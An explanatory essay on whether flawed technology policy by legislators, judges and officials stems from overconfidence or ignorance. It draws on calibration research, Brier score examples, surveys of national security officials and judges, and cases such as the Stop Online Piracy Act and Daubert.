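# Overconfidence and Ignorance in Technology Policy: Officials, Judges and Their Advisers

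## How overconfidence differs from ignorance

Legislators, judges and regulators regularly decide questions about technologies in which they have no training, such as what an internet provider must block, which genetic tests a state should require, and whether an AI model contains copies of the books in its training data. Some of these decisions rest on mistakes about how the technology works. The usual explanation is ignorance, meaning that the people in charge knew too little and had nobody on their staff who knew more. A competing explanation is overconfidence, which means being more certain of a belief, or of one's own ability, than the evidence supports.

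An official can be ignorant or overconfident without being both. Someone who knows nothing about encryption and admits it will probably ask an engineer, while someone who knows a little and feels sure may see no need to. The remedies also differ, because hiring experts should help with ignorance, but an overconfident official may not consult them.

### The dispute over expertise in Congress

The best-known argument that the problem is ignorance comes from *Bring in the Nerds*, a paper published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Graves and Kosar (2018) argued that the US Congress lacks both the knowledge and the staff to legislate on technology. Few members come from science or engineering, and expertise counts for little in winning committee seats. By their figures, roughly 40 percent of Capitol Hill staff were under 24, and half of all congressional staff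 worked outside Washington, mostly on constituents' problems. Their main remedy was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency that Congress had closed in 1995. Kosar made the case again in *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap*, a 2019 essay for the online journal Cato Unbound. Kosar conceded there that most legislators will never have the time or the wish to study gene editing, and therefore wanted experts working beside them.

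Will Rinehart, then at the American Action Forum, another Washington think tank, accepted much of the description but doubted the proposed remedy. Rinehart (2019), in *Tech Expertise in Congress, Additional Thoughts*, repeats a former staffer's count of seven people with formal technical training among 3,500 legislative staff. He wrote that policymakers are normal people, and that if they become more proficient in technology, they will also become overconfident. He cited two bodies of research. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, had collected more than 82,000 forecasts from political experts, who did worse than random choice. In some fields, events they had called impossible happened 20 or 30 percent of the time. A survey of government employees by Liu, Stoutenborough and Vedlitz had found that the more experienced ones tended to overrate their own expertise on climate change, and that those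 who overrated it leaned towards riskier policies. Rinehart concluded that Congress needs "better methods of judgement" more than an injection of expertise, but did not say which methods.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics, and their poor record does not by itself show that people who knew less would have done better. The survey of government employees is more relevant, but it reports only a correlation on a single subject. Rinehart and Kosar are also less opposed than they look, because Rinehart warns about legislators who become proficient themselves, whereas Kosar wants to leave legislators much as they are and give them advisers. The main question between them is whether a lawmaker who already feels sure would consult the adviser at all.

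A third view is that the institution is at fault. In *The Congressional Futures Office*, Tudor and Warner (2019) found Congress flooded with information. Members and staff opened reports and other products of its research service more than 658,000 times in 2017. They argue that Congress has lost "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. The House held about 6,000 hearings a year in the 1970s and 2,000 in 2014. In the Congress of 2013 and 2014, roughly 40 percent of major legislation skipped the committees. If they are right, a law can go wrong even when the relevant knowledge was available and nobody was overconfident.

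### Three kinds of overconfidence, and a way to score them

Psychologists long used one word for several errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, separated three of them.

Overestimation is thinking one's knowledge or performance is better than it is, as the experienced government employees did when they overrated their grasp of climate change. Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others, as when a committee chair believes she understands facial recognition better than her colleagues but would score in the bottom half on a quiz. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is true. At a 2018 House hearing with Google's chief executive, Representative Lamar Smith stated as fact that 96 percent of Google's search results came from liberal sources. According to the press report that Rinehart quotes, a simple search was enough to disprove the figure,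 and Smith still believed that Google was manipulating the results after hearing otherwise.

These three errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks both errors reverse. Understanding a new technology is hard for most legislators, so one would expect many of them to say sincerely that the engineers know more, yet still overestimate their own understanding. Saying "I'm no expert" is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. Overprecision was the most persistent of the three errors in their data, and *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* calls it the least understood. It probably also matters most for lawmaking, because a statute binds everyone to one belief about a technology.

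Detecting overprecision requires comparing people's stated confidence with results. Calibration is how closely the two match. About 70 percent of the statements that a well-calibrated person is 70 percent sure of turn out to be true. Moore and Healy give the example of people who are at least 90 percent sure they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, when 20 percent of them scored above 5.

The Brier score measures this. It is the average of (p − o)² over all the statements, where p is the stated probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better.

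Suppose an official assigns a 90 percent probability to each of ten statements about a technology, and six are true. The penalty is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, for each true statement and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, for each false one. The total is 0.06 + 3.24 = 3.30, and the average is 0.33. If the official had said 60 percent each time, the penalties would have been 0.16 for each true statement and 0.36 for each false one, for an average of 0.24. Someone who says 50 percent every time averages 0.25, however many of the statements are true.

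| Stated probability for all ten | Cost of each true statement | Cost of each false statement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The official has the same knowledge in the top two rows. Stating it honestly scores slightly better than admitting to knowing nothing, while stating it with false certainty scores much worse. Calibration still differs from knowledge, because the official who says 60 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the true statements from the false ones. Jeffrey Friedman's survey applies this kind of scoring to national security officials.

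### Simple pictures and the feeling of understanding

Legislators need some picture of a machine to write laws about it. A lay model is a non-specialist's simple picture of how a technology works. *The People versus Behavioral Science* notes that researchers in fields from physics to economics have studied such pictures under several names, including "folk", "everyday" and "untutored" knowledge. A lay model can be useful. A lawmaker's comparison of the internet to "a series of tubes", which Graves and Kosar list among the embarrassments of Congress, is not a bad first picture of network congestion. A lay model causes trouble when someone draws conclusions from it that it cannot support. In 2011 Nevada's legislature defined self-driving technology as whatever lets a machine "duplicate or mimic" human behaviour, a definition that included ordinary cruise control.

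Laypeople often model a new technology on an older one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) describes policymakers who swap a hard question for an easier one without noticing. Its main example is the British Locomotives Act of 1865, which required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-powered vehicle with a red flag. According to the paper, Parliament was legislating against the danger of a bolting horse, which steam engines hardly posed, and did not repeal the rule until 1896. The institute sees the same error in rules that treat generative AI models like older data tools, whose risks engineers could manage by making the tools more precise. The institute is arguing against early regulation of AI, and its example shows only that an old model shaped a new rule, not how confident members of Parliament were in that model.

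Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied why people trust such pictures in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of these, they had to write a step-by-step causal explanation. Next they answered a question that required a real grasp of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again, this time lower.

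Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they understand how something works, but become less confident when they have to explain it. They overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. A legislator who often uses a search engine knows how to operate it, but may not know how it produces its results. Later researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices, which gives Rinehart's warning some support. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that easy access to answers, from search engines and now from AI, may deepen it.

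### Whether the least informed are the surest

There would be little point in separating overconfidence from ignorance if the two always went together. The study that comes closest to showing that they do is about food. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed genetically modified food, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how well they understood it. Participants then answered 15 true-or-false questions on general science, scored from −45 to 45. With each step up the scale of opposition, the science score fell by about 1.35 points, while self-rated understanding rose by about a quarter of a point on its own seven-point scale. From the lowest level of opposition to the highest, that is a drop of roughly eight points in the science score and a rise of a point and a half in self-rated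 understanding. Among the most extreme opponents, those with lower science scores rated their understanding higher.

The pattern held when Fernbach and colleagues reversed the order of the questions, and again when they asked about gene therapy. In France and Germany, self-rated understanding rose with opposition as it had in the United States, but the fall in knowledge was too small to be statistically significant. On climate change, where political loyalty strongly affects people's views, they found no significant pattern.

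In *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, Claire Robinson (2019) of the campaign group GMWatch objected that a quiz on textbook facts does not measure whether people understand the issue, including its politics. GMWatch opposes genetically modified food, but the objection has some merit, because participants rated their understanding of one subject and were tested on another. However, the results barely changed when the researchers counted only the questions on genetics. In a follow-up, 73 percent of respondents gave food safety or health as their main reason for opposition, so biology was at least relevant to their concerns.

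The opponents' confidence seems to have been sincere. A later study by Light, Fernbach and two colleagues, which Marginal Revolution's *Confidently Wrong* (2025) describes, tested this with money. People who rejected the scientific consensus on subjects such as vaccination and nuclear power were more willing to bet on their answers to basic science questions, and they lost.

Larger surveys complicate the picture more seriously. Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2019), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, used 84,469 interviews conducted in 34 countries between 1989 and 2005. They counted a wrong answer as a sign of overconfidence when the person could have said "don't know". People who knew least mostly said "don't know", and wrong answers peaked among people with middling knowledge. This measure cannot show overconfidence in people with near-perfect scores, but it could have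 shown it in people with low scores and mostly did not. The published version, *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (2023), reports that people with middling knowledge also had the least positive attitudes to science.

In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,051 British adults. The strongest supporters of genetic science and its harshest critics both felt they understood it well, but only the supporters did. There were few critics at the extreme, 47 on one question and 29 on the other, and attitude accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well people thought they understood the science.

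None of these people were answering as officials, and the studies differ on where overconfidence is greatest. But they all show that people's certainty can differ from their knowledge, and that the gap can be measured. The result on middling knowledge is awkward for anyone who wants to educate lawmakers, because a short briefing moves a person from knowing nothing to knowing a little. These surveys cannot establish whether a briefing would make legislators overconfident, as a little scientific knowledge seems to do to the public.

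### Telling the two apart in a real case

Legislators seldom attach probabilities to what they say, so we can't compute Brier scores for their laws. We can instead ask what the people who made a law or ruling asserted as fact, what showed their certainty (such as holding no hearing, refusing advice or fixing a figure in law), what they could have known at the time, and what eventually corrected the error.

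The Stop Online Piracy Act of 2011 is one of the main examples in Graves and Kosar. Its sponsors assumed that internet providers could cut off pirate sites without harming anything else. As the House Judiciary Committee was amending the bill, Representative Jason Chaffetz, who knew that he lacked technical knowledge, said Congress was about to reconfigure the internet "without bringing in the nerds". His remark is a sign of how certain the bill's supporters were. They could have known about the problem, because Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, had already warned publicly that the bill would undermine work on DNSSEC, a system for checking that an internet address is genuine. The bill died after a public backlash and then opposition within the Obama administration. Graves and Kosar classify the episode as a case of missing expertise, but it fits overconfidence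 at least as well, since engineers were easy to find and the committee was pressing on without them.

Turning down advice is much better evidence of an official's certainty than the lack of a hearing. Tudor and Warner describe a decline in congressional hearings, so the lack of one may reflect only how Congress now works.

Even good evidence that an official was certain can be explained in two other ways. One is that politicians gain by sounding sure, whatever they privately think. Rinehart reads the Google hearing this way. He argues that round-the-clock news has turned congressional offices towards publicity and away from policy analysis, and that members who care how they appear in search results will ask about search results. Tudor and Warner likewise find that Congress uses technical analysis more often to justify action than to evaluate it. The same explanation could apply to the piracy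 bill, because it set Hollywood against the technology companies and members had reasons to take a side. If members had to bet on their claims, their bets would show what they believed. Without bets, the nearest substitutes are what officials said in private and what they did when they stood to lose something by being wrong.

The other rival explanation is hindsight. Once a law has failed, the mistake looks obvious and the lawmakers look reckless. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, remarks that people who tell stories of overconfidence and downfall have rarely assessed the overconfidence beforehand. Asking what was knowable guards against this, provided the answer shows when it was knowable. Baker's warning counts because it came before the committee's debate. But the question doesn't correct for how cases come to notice, since lawmakers who were just as sure and just as badly advised, but happened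 to be right, leave no scandal to study.

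## What surveys of officials show about their confidence

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials, who advise governments on war and diplomacy. They came from more than forty countries, all NATO allies or partners. Nobody has scored legislators in this way on a large scale. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, collected the judgments between 2015 and 2023 at four military colleges: the National War College in the United States, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and Norway's school for defence intelligence. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to study at a college of this kind. About a quarter of the participants were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. More than 90 percent of most classes took part, so the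 results do not come only from people who were keen to participate.

Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most of the statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, or whether Saudi Arabia exports more oil than all other countries put together. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

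Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time (the article's introduction says 58). Those they gave an 80 percent chance were true 55 percent of the time, so the officials were barely more accurate at the higher level of confidence. When they claimed complete certainty by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Among officials who answered in words instead of numbers, 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The error appeared in all nineteen classes, among both soldiers and civilians, and among both men and women. Moore and Healy call this kind of error overprecision.

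Their careers seem to have done little to protect them from overconfidence. Friedman compared them with 775 people recruited online who took the same survey as one of the War College classes. When the online recruits said 80 percent, they too were right 55 percent of the time. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, were right 75 percent of the time when they said 80 percent, though they were answering different questions.

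### How certainty cancelled out knowledge

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 percent to everything. Sixteen percent did worse than they could have expected from picking probabilities at random.

It would be wrong to conclude that they knew nothing. Of the statements they rated at 90 percent, 57 percent were true, and of those they rated at 10 percent, 32 percent were true. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones. The Brier score can be split into three parts that show what happened to this knowledge:

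Brier score = variance − discrimination + miscalibration

Variance depends only on the questions and equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of statements that are true. Discrimination measures how well a person separates true statements from false ones. If statements given the same probability are grouped together, discrimination is the average squared gap between the share true in each group and b. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share true in that group.

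Suppose an official assigns a probability of 90 percent to a hundred statements and 10 percent to another hundred, and the statements prove true as often as they did for Friedman's officials at those levels. Then 57 of the first hundred are true and 32 of the second, so b is 0.445 and the variance is 0.247. The share of true statements in each group differs from b by 0.125, and squaring that difference gives a discrimination of 0.016. The gaps between stated and actual frequency are 0.33 and 0.22, and their squares average 0.079. The score is 0.247 − 0.016 + 0.079, or 0.310. If the official had said 57 and 32 percent instead, the last term would be zero and the score would be 0.231.

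Friedman's data can therefore separate overconfidence from ignorance. The imaginary official knows something but still scores worse than someone who admits to knowing nothing, because false certainty worsens the score about five times as much as the knowledge improves it. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of the real officials would have scored better if they had been less certain of every judgment. Ignorance still matters, though. If the imaginary official's stated confidence matched their accuracy perfectly, they would beat constant 50 percent answers by only 0.019, which shows little knowledge for a professional.

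The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were considering. Friedman tested this by reversing some questions. Half the participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110 percent on average, and the total was over 100 for 244 of them. Friedman advises weighing several explanations at once. In 2002, American analysts instead concentrated on whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for nuclear centrifuges, when the tubes were for ordinary rockets. A legislative committee may run the same risk, since it usually considers one bill at a time and hears that the bill will work.

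### Two minutes of reading

Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading an account of how earlier classes had done. It included a graph of stated against actual frequencies and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. These officials' Brier scores averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not see the account.

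That improvement took very little effort and equals about a quarter of a standard deviation. Friedman attributes 91 percent of it to greater caution, as the average distance of the officials' answers from 50 percent fell from 28 points to 23. The reading did little to help them tell true statements from false ones, and their score of 0.274 was still worse than the score for answering 50 percent every time. Each official took the survey only once, straight after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasted even a week.

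The survey has other limits. The officials answered quickly, without consulting colleagues or reports, and their answers had no consequences. Friedman accepts that the results measure intuition, but argues that first impressions influence later analysis and that leaders often act on them. In Friedman's account, senior members of the George W. Bush administration went to war in Iraq on an intuitive assumption that the country would be easy to stabilise. But many people work on a statute, and Friedman says it is unclear whether institutions generally reduce individual overconfidence or amplify it. The questions covered military, economic and political affairs, and none of the published examples is about how a technology works. Someone who is too sure about oil exports may be more careful about encryption.

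### Canadian analysts who were not sure enough

Forecasts that officials make in their ordinary work can look very different. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside their division later recorded what had happened.

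The forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. The analysts erred mainly by being underconfident. Events they thought likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. The table compares their scores with those of the imaginary official above.

| | Variance | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
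| Imaginary official, using Friedman's figures for 90 and 10 percent | 0.247 | 0.016 | 0.079 | 0.310 |
| Canadian analysts, from Mandel and Barnes | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.016 | 0.074 |

The two groups differ most in discrimination. The Canadian analysts were more modest, but above all they knew far more about their questions. Most had postgraduate degrees and were writing about regions they followed for a living, whereas Friedman's officials had to answer whatever the survey contained.

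The working conditions also differed. A manager reviewed each analyst's forecasts, and analysts normally consulted other experts and officials while drafting. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to defend a forecast to sceptical readers made the analysts cautious. Their data give this some support. Underconfidence was greater on forecasts that mattered more to policymakers and on harder questions, although hard questions usually make people more overconfident.

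The analysts' forecasts still scored well when Mandel and Barnes put back the ones they had first excluded. Some of these used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert to a number, and others had unclear outcomes. With each group put back, and the vague forecasts treated as 50 percent guesses, the Brier score rose to 0.097 at most. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found underconfidence again in 2,013 forecasts and no sign that easy topics explained the analysts' skill.

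Formal intelligence work does not always produce caution, however. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. It is also hard to say how much of the Canadian result is due to accountability, because the analysts differed from Friedman's officials in many other ways.

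Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, later tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of large cities, with no manager to satisfy. If accountability had kept analysts cautious, they should now have been overconfident, as Kelly and Mandel predicted. The prediction held for only one of the two types of question. When the analysts had to say whether one city was larger than another, they were correct 80 percent of the time before any training, and their confidence was lower than that. When they had to give a range that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population, the ranges were much too narrow. Because the same people made opposite errors on the same subject depending on the form of the question, it is risky to treat overconfidence as a fixed trait of officials or to apply Friedman's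 figures to lawmakers.

The analysts then took a three-to-four-hour commercial course in calibration, with repeated tests and feedback on each. Afterwards their ranges were better calibrated, but they became more underconfident on the two-city questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly lowered the analysts' confidence in general and did not teach them when to be confident.

Friedman's two minutes of reading may have worked the same way, since most of the gain also came from lower certainty. A general warning against overconfidence helps people who are too sure but harms those who are not sure enough. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, by Mandel and Philip Tetlock, criticizes intelligence agencies for warning analysts against overconfidence but almost never against underconfidence. The same problem could arise in a legislature, where a member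 who has learned to discount every technical claim by the same amount would also discount an engineer's correct warning.

### Whether experience makes officials surer

*Bureaucratic expertise, overconfidence, and policy choice* (Liu, Stoutenborough and Vedlitz, 2017) surveyed 579 officials in agencies whose work relates to climate change. Rinehart used this survey against the case for more expertise. Officials with more experience, and those with jobs closer to the subject, rated their own expertise higher. Officials who overrated their expertise tended to prefer riskier policies, even after the researchers controlled for political ideology, attitudes and personal background.

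This is overestimation, a different error from the one in Friedman's survey. The link with policy could have several causes. For example, people with a bold temperament might both rate themselves highly and like risky policies. A risky climate policy is also not necessarily mistaken.

In the Canadian forecasts, by contrast, senior analysts were better than junior ones at predicting what would happen, and the two groups were equally underconfident. This is weak evidence because there were only fifteen analysts, but it suggests that experience need not make people overconfident, at least when someone else reviews their work.

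*The expertise paradox* reports two experiments with Swedish politicians that come closer to showing cause and effect. On subjects in which they had expertise, politicians were more likely to dismiss voters' appeals and less willing to accept that the opposing view might be the majority's. In the second experiment, making politicians feel like experts raised their self-confidence. These results bear on a question Rinehart and Kosar left open, whether a lawmaker who feels sure would listen to an adviser. The politicians were responding to voters, though, and might treat an engineer differently.

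### Optimism about new weapons

None of the evidence so far concerns technology directly. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) recounts how American defence officials expected too much from new weapons. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, once worked on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee.

In 1966 the Secretary of the Army, Stanley Resor, told Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved" in Nike-X, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The programme that grew out of it opened one site in 1975 and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. In 2021 the Navy cancelled the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, after spending about $500 million on it over fifteen years. The barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships could not easily supply the power.

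The airborne laser failed for a different reason. It was mounted on a modified Boeing 747 and meant to destroy missiles just after launch. Sheila Widnall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, suggested that it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. Robert Gates, as Secretary of Defense, objected that a fleet of 747s would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, a problem that someone who knew little about lasers could see.

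It is hard to tell how many of these officials believed what they said. Lin points out that a programme manager competing for money has little reason to be frank about defects. The manager may be exaggerating deliberately or may have come to believe a convenient story. Caspar Weinberger, then Secretary of Defense, defended Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles by calling its goal "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions". That sounds like wishful thinking, but it could equally have been salesmanship. Friedman's survey is useful here because its participants were overconfident even though they had no budget to protect and gained nothing by sounding certain.

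Lin's essay cannot show how often confident officials are wrong, because it does not count the predictions that came true. It also includes an example of officials underestimating a technology. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS, saying that its future users had not formally established a need for it. Lin concludes that people tend to expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run.

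Lin's remedies include independent technical reviews, spending that depends on tested progress, and programme managers with a scientific or engineering background. To support the last, Lin cites research on company boards that suggests expertise reduces overconfidence. The survey of climate officials seems to contradict this, but the officials were rating themselves, whereas a board checks a chief executive's judgment. Expertise may therefore do more good in a reviewer than in the person who makes the decision.

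Lin finds similar language about AI. General James Rainey, who led the command responsible for modernising the US Army, compared the current period to the nuclear arms race and perhaps even the Industrial Revolution. Lin reads these statements mainly as signs of what officials consider important, and asks people to judge each use of AI separately. Some uses already work well, such as a system that predicts part failures in more than 3,000 Air Force aircraft. Others have failed badly. In a test reported in 2021, an experimental AI model for spotting missiles was right only about 25 percent of the time when the viewing angle changed, yet it assigned 90 percent confidence to its wrong answers. An official who relied on that figure would also have been overconfident, because of the model's error rather than their own intuition.

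### What officials say about their own knowledge of AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,028 elected officials of counties, towns and townships. About half were surveyed in mid-2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and half in mid-2023, after its release. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI now, 52 percent said no (54 percent according to the article's results section) and 30 percent said yes. This suggests that most were not simply overconfident about AI. Many also admitted uncertainty about particular effects. For example, 22 percent said they did not know what AI would do to the US economy.

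Officials' admission that they are badly informed is evidence against simple overconfidence, and it gives them a reason to seek advice. But 57 percent of them thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, so most saw no urgent need for it.

The officials had opinions about AI even though they felt uninformed. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023, and the share who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. This is consistent, because someone can want a technology regulated because it is poorly understood. But it means that low ratings of their own knowledge will not keep officials from acting.

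Hatz and colleagues did not test what the officials knew, so their survey cannot show whether the 30 percent who felt informed were right. If those officials also take the lead on AI policy, it matters more whether their confidence is justified than whether the average official's is. The more modest majority could still be overconfident about specific points. An official may say "I don't know much about AI" and still be certain that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. The survey is also more than three years old, and officials have had much more contact with AI since then.

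The evidence on members of Congress is only anecdotal. In Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem* (2023), several members rated their understanding of AI from one to ten. Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself about 1.5, and Representative Nancy Mace gave herself "eight or nine". Representative Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, and Representative Don Bacon, who said he had read a couple of books about AI, both chose about five. The two men may know the same amount, but more probably Lieu has a better idea of how much there is to know, in which case the ratings cannot be compared.

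No known survey tests legislators' knowledge of AI and compares the results with how they rate their own knowledge. Such a survey would not be especially difficult to carry out. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* tested what legislators know about the budgetary effects of proposals and found their beliefs inaccurate and biased. Friedman's method would suit AI well because participants give a probability for each statement, which reveals false certainty even in people who call themselves ignorant. Administering Friedman's survey, processing the answers and giving participants individual feedback took about twenty minutes per class.

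## Judges, scientific evidence and the Loomis sentencing case

Researchers have tested judges more often than legislators. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave a questionnaire to 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle pre-trial disputes and smaller cases in the US federal courts. They asked the judges how often appeal courts had overturned their decisions, compared with those of the other judges in the room. Fifty-six percent put themselves in the quarter with the fewest reversals, and nearly 88 percent put themselves in the half with the fewest.

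This looks like overplacement, but appeal courts seldom overturn magistrate judges, so many of these judges may never have been overturned and may have had good reason to rank themselves near the top. Moore and Healy's findings on hard tasks suggest that the same judges might have ranked themselves modestly on molecular biology.

The other four tests measured errors in reasoning, namely anchoring (giving too much weight to a number that happens to be at hand), framing (choosing differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses), hindsight bias and the inverse fallacy. All five biases affected the judges' decisions, although the judges resisted framing and the inverse fallacy somewhat better than laypeople.

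The inverse fallacy matters most for scientific evidence. It means confusing the chance of seeing some evidence if a claim is true with the chance that the claim is true given the evidence. The judges read about a barrel that broke loose at a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers there secured one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90 percent chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one had a 1 percent chance. The judges had to estimate the chance that the workers had secured this barrel carelessly.

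Out of 100,000 barrels, the workers would secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those would break loose. Of the 99,900 secured properly, 999 would also break loose. Carelessness therefore accounts for 90 of 1,089 accidents, or about 8 percent. Some 40 percent of the judges chose the right range, 0 to 25 percent, but just as many chose 76 to 100 percent. A judge who makes this mistake about a facial recognition match will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

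### The duty to screen experts

Federal judges have had to evaluate science for themselves since 1993, when the Supreme Court decided Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals. Two families had blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's birth defects. Until then, many courts had admitted expert evidence if specialists generally accepted its methods. The Court told judges to decide whether the expert's reasoning was scientifically valid. It suggested considering whether anyone could test the theory and prove it wrong (its falsifiability), whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often the method gave wrong answers (its error rate) and whether specialists accepted it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now includes this duty, and many states have similar rules.

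Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that the justices were "confident that federal judges possess the capacity to undertake this review". But Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that he was "at a loss" to know what falsifiability meant here, and suspected that some other judges would be too.

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Most of the judges approved of their duty to screen scientific evidence and called the Daubert criteria useful. But only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few could explain error rate. Roughly half said their education had prepared them adequately for the scientific evidence they faced.

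The gap between that half and the one in twenty suggests that judges overestimated their understanding, although the test was partly one of vocabulary. A judge may know that a theory should be testable without recognising the term "falsifiability". Misunderstanding an error rate is harder to excuse. Most of the judges did understand peer review and general acceptance, the two criteria that let a judge rely on what scientists already think. Blackmun had been confident that judges could do the harder job of evaluating the reasoning itself. The other half of the judges said they were badly prepared, so they were not overconfident in this sense, and one would expect them to look for help.

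### Why judges seldom appoint their own experts

A federal judge who needs help with scientific evidence can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. The judge may pick someone or ask the parties for names, and the expert must agree to serve. The expert reports to both sides, and either side may question the expert under oath before the trial and cross-examine them during it. In most civil cases the parties share the expert's fee. The parties can still call their own experts.

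Judges rarely use the rule. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, and reported in 1993 that only about one in five had ever appointed a neutral expert, and about half of those had done so just once. Yet 87 percent of the judges thought such an expert could be helpful in at least some cases.

Steiner-Dillon (2019), in *Epistemic Exceptionalism*, attributes the rarity partly to overconfidence. Epistemic exceptionalism is the belief that judges reason more competently and fairly than ordinary people. Steiner-Dillon accepts that federal judges are unusually able, but argues that courts greatly exaggerate the difference. Much of the evidence comes from how courts treat rules that guard against bias. Rule 403, for example, lets a judge exclude evidence that is much more prejudicial than informative. Its text does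 not limit it to jury trials, but appeal courts have held that it does not apply when a judge decides alone. In Schultz v. Butcher, a boating accident case, the trial judge excluded evidence that a defendant had been drinking. The appeal court threw out the judgment, reasoning that a judge can disregard improper inferences.

Judges seldom appoint neutral experts under Rule 706. Steiner-Dillon's explanation is that judges who do not notice a gap in their understanding will not ask anyone to fill it. This is plausible, but how courts apply Rule 403 is only indirect evidence for it.

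The judges in Cecil and Willging's survey gave other reasons. Many saw appointing an expert as an extraordinary step, because American courts expect each side to find its own evidence and attack the other's. Some worried about who would pay, or doubted that a truly neutral expert existed. Judges often realised only just before trial that the parties' experts would be no help, when it was too late to find another.

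These reasons do not rule out Steiner-Dillon's explanation. A judge can believe in neutral experts in general and never recognise that the current case needs one, which would explain how 87 percent could approve of appointing them when 80 percent had never done so. Realising too late that one needs help is also close to what Steiner-Dillon describes. Cost and loyalty to the adversarial process are different, since they would deter even a judge who knew they needed help. Steiner-Dillon wants to make appointment the normal course, so that a judge would need a reason not to do it. That would help a judge who fails to notice the need, but the expert would still have to be paid.

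Steiner-Dillon also suspects a deeper motive, namely that courts depend on public belief in their competence. If so, some judges may know they need help but avoid asking for it in public. Like politicians who gain by sounding sure, they would look overconfident without being so.

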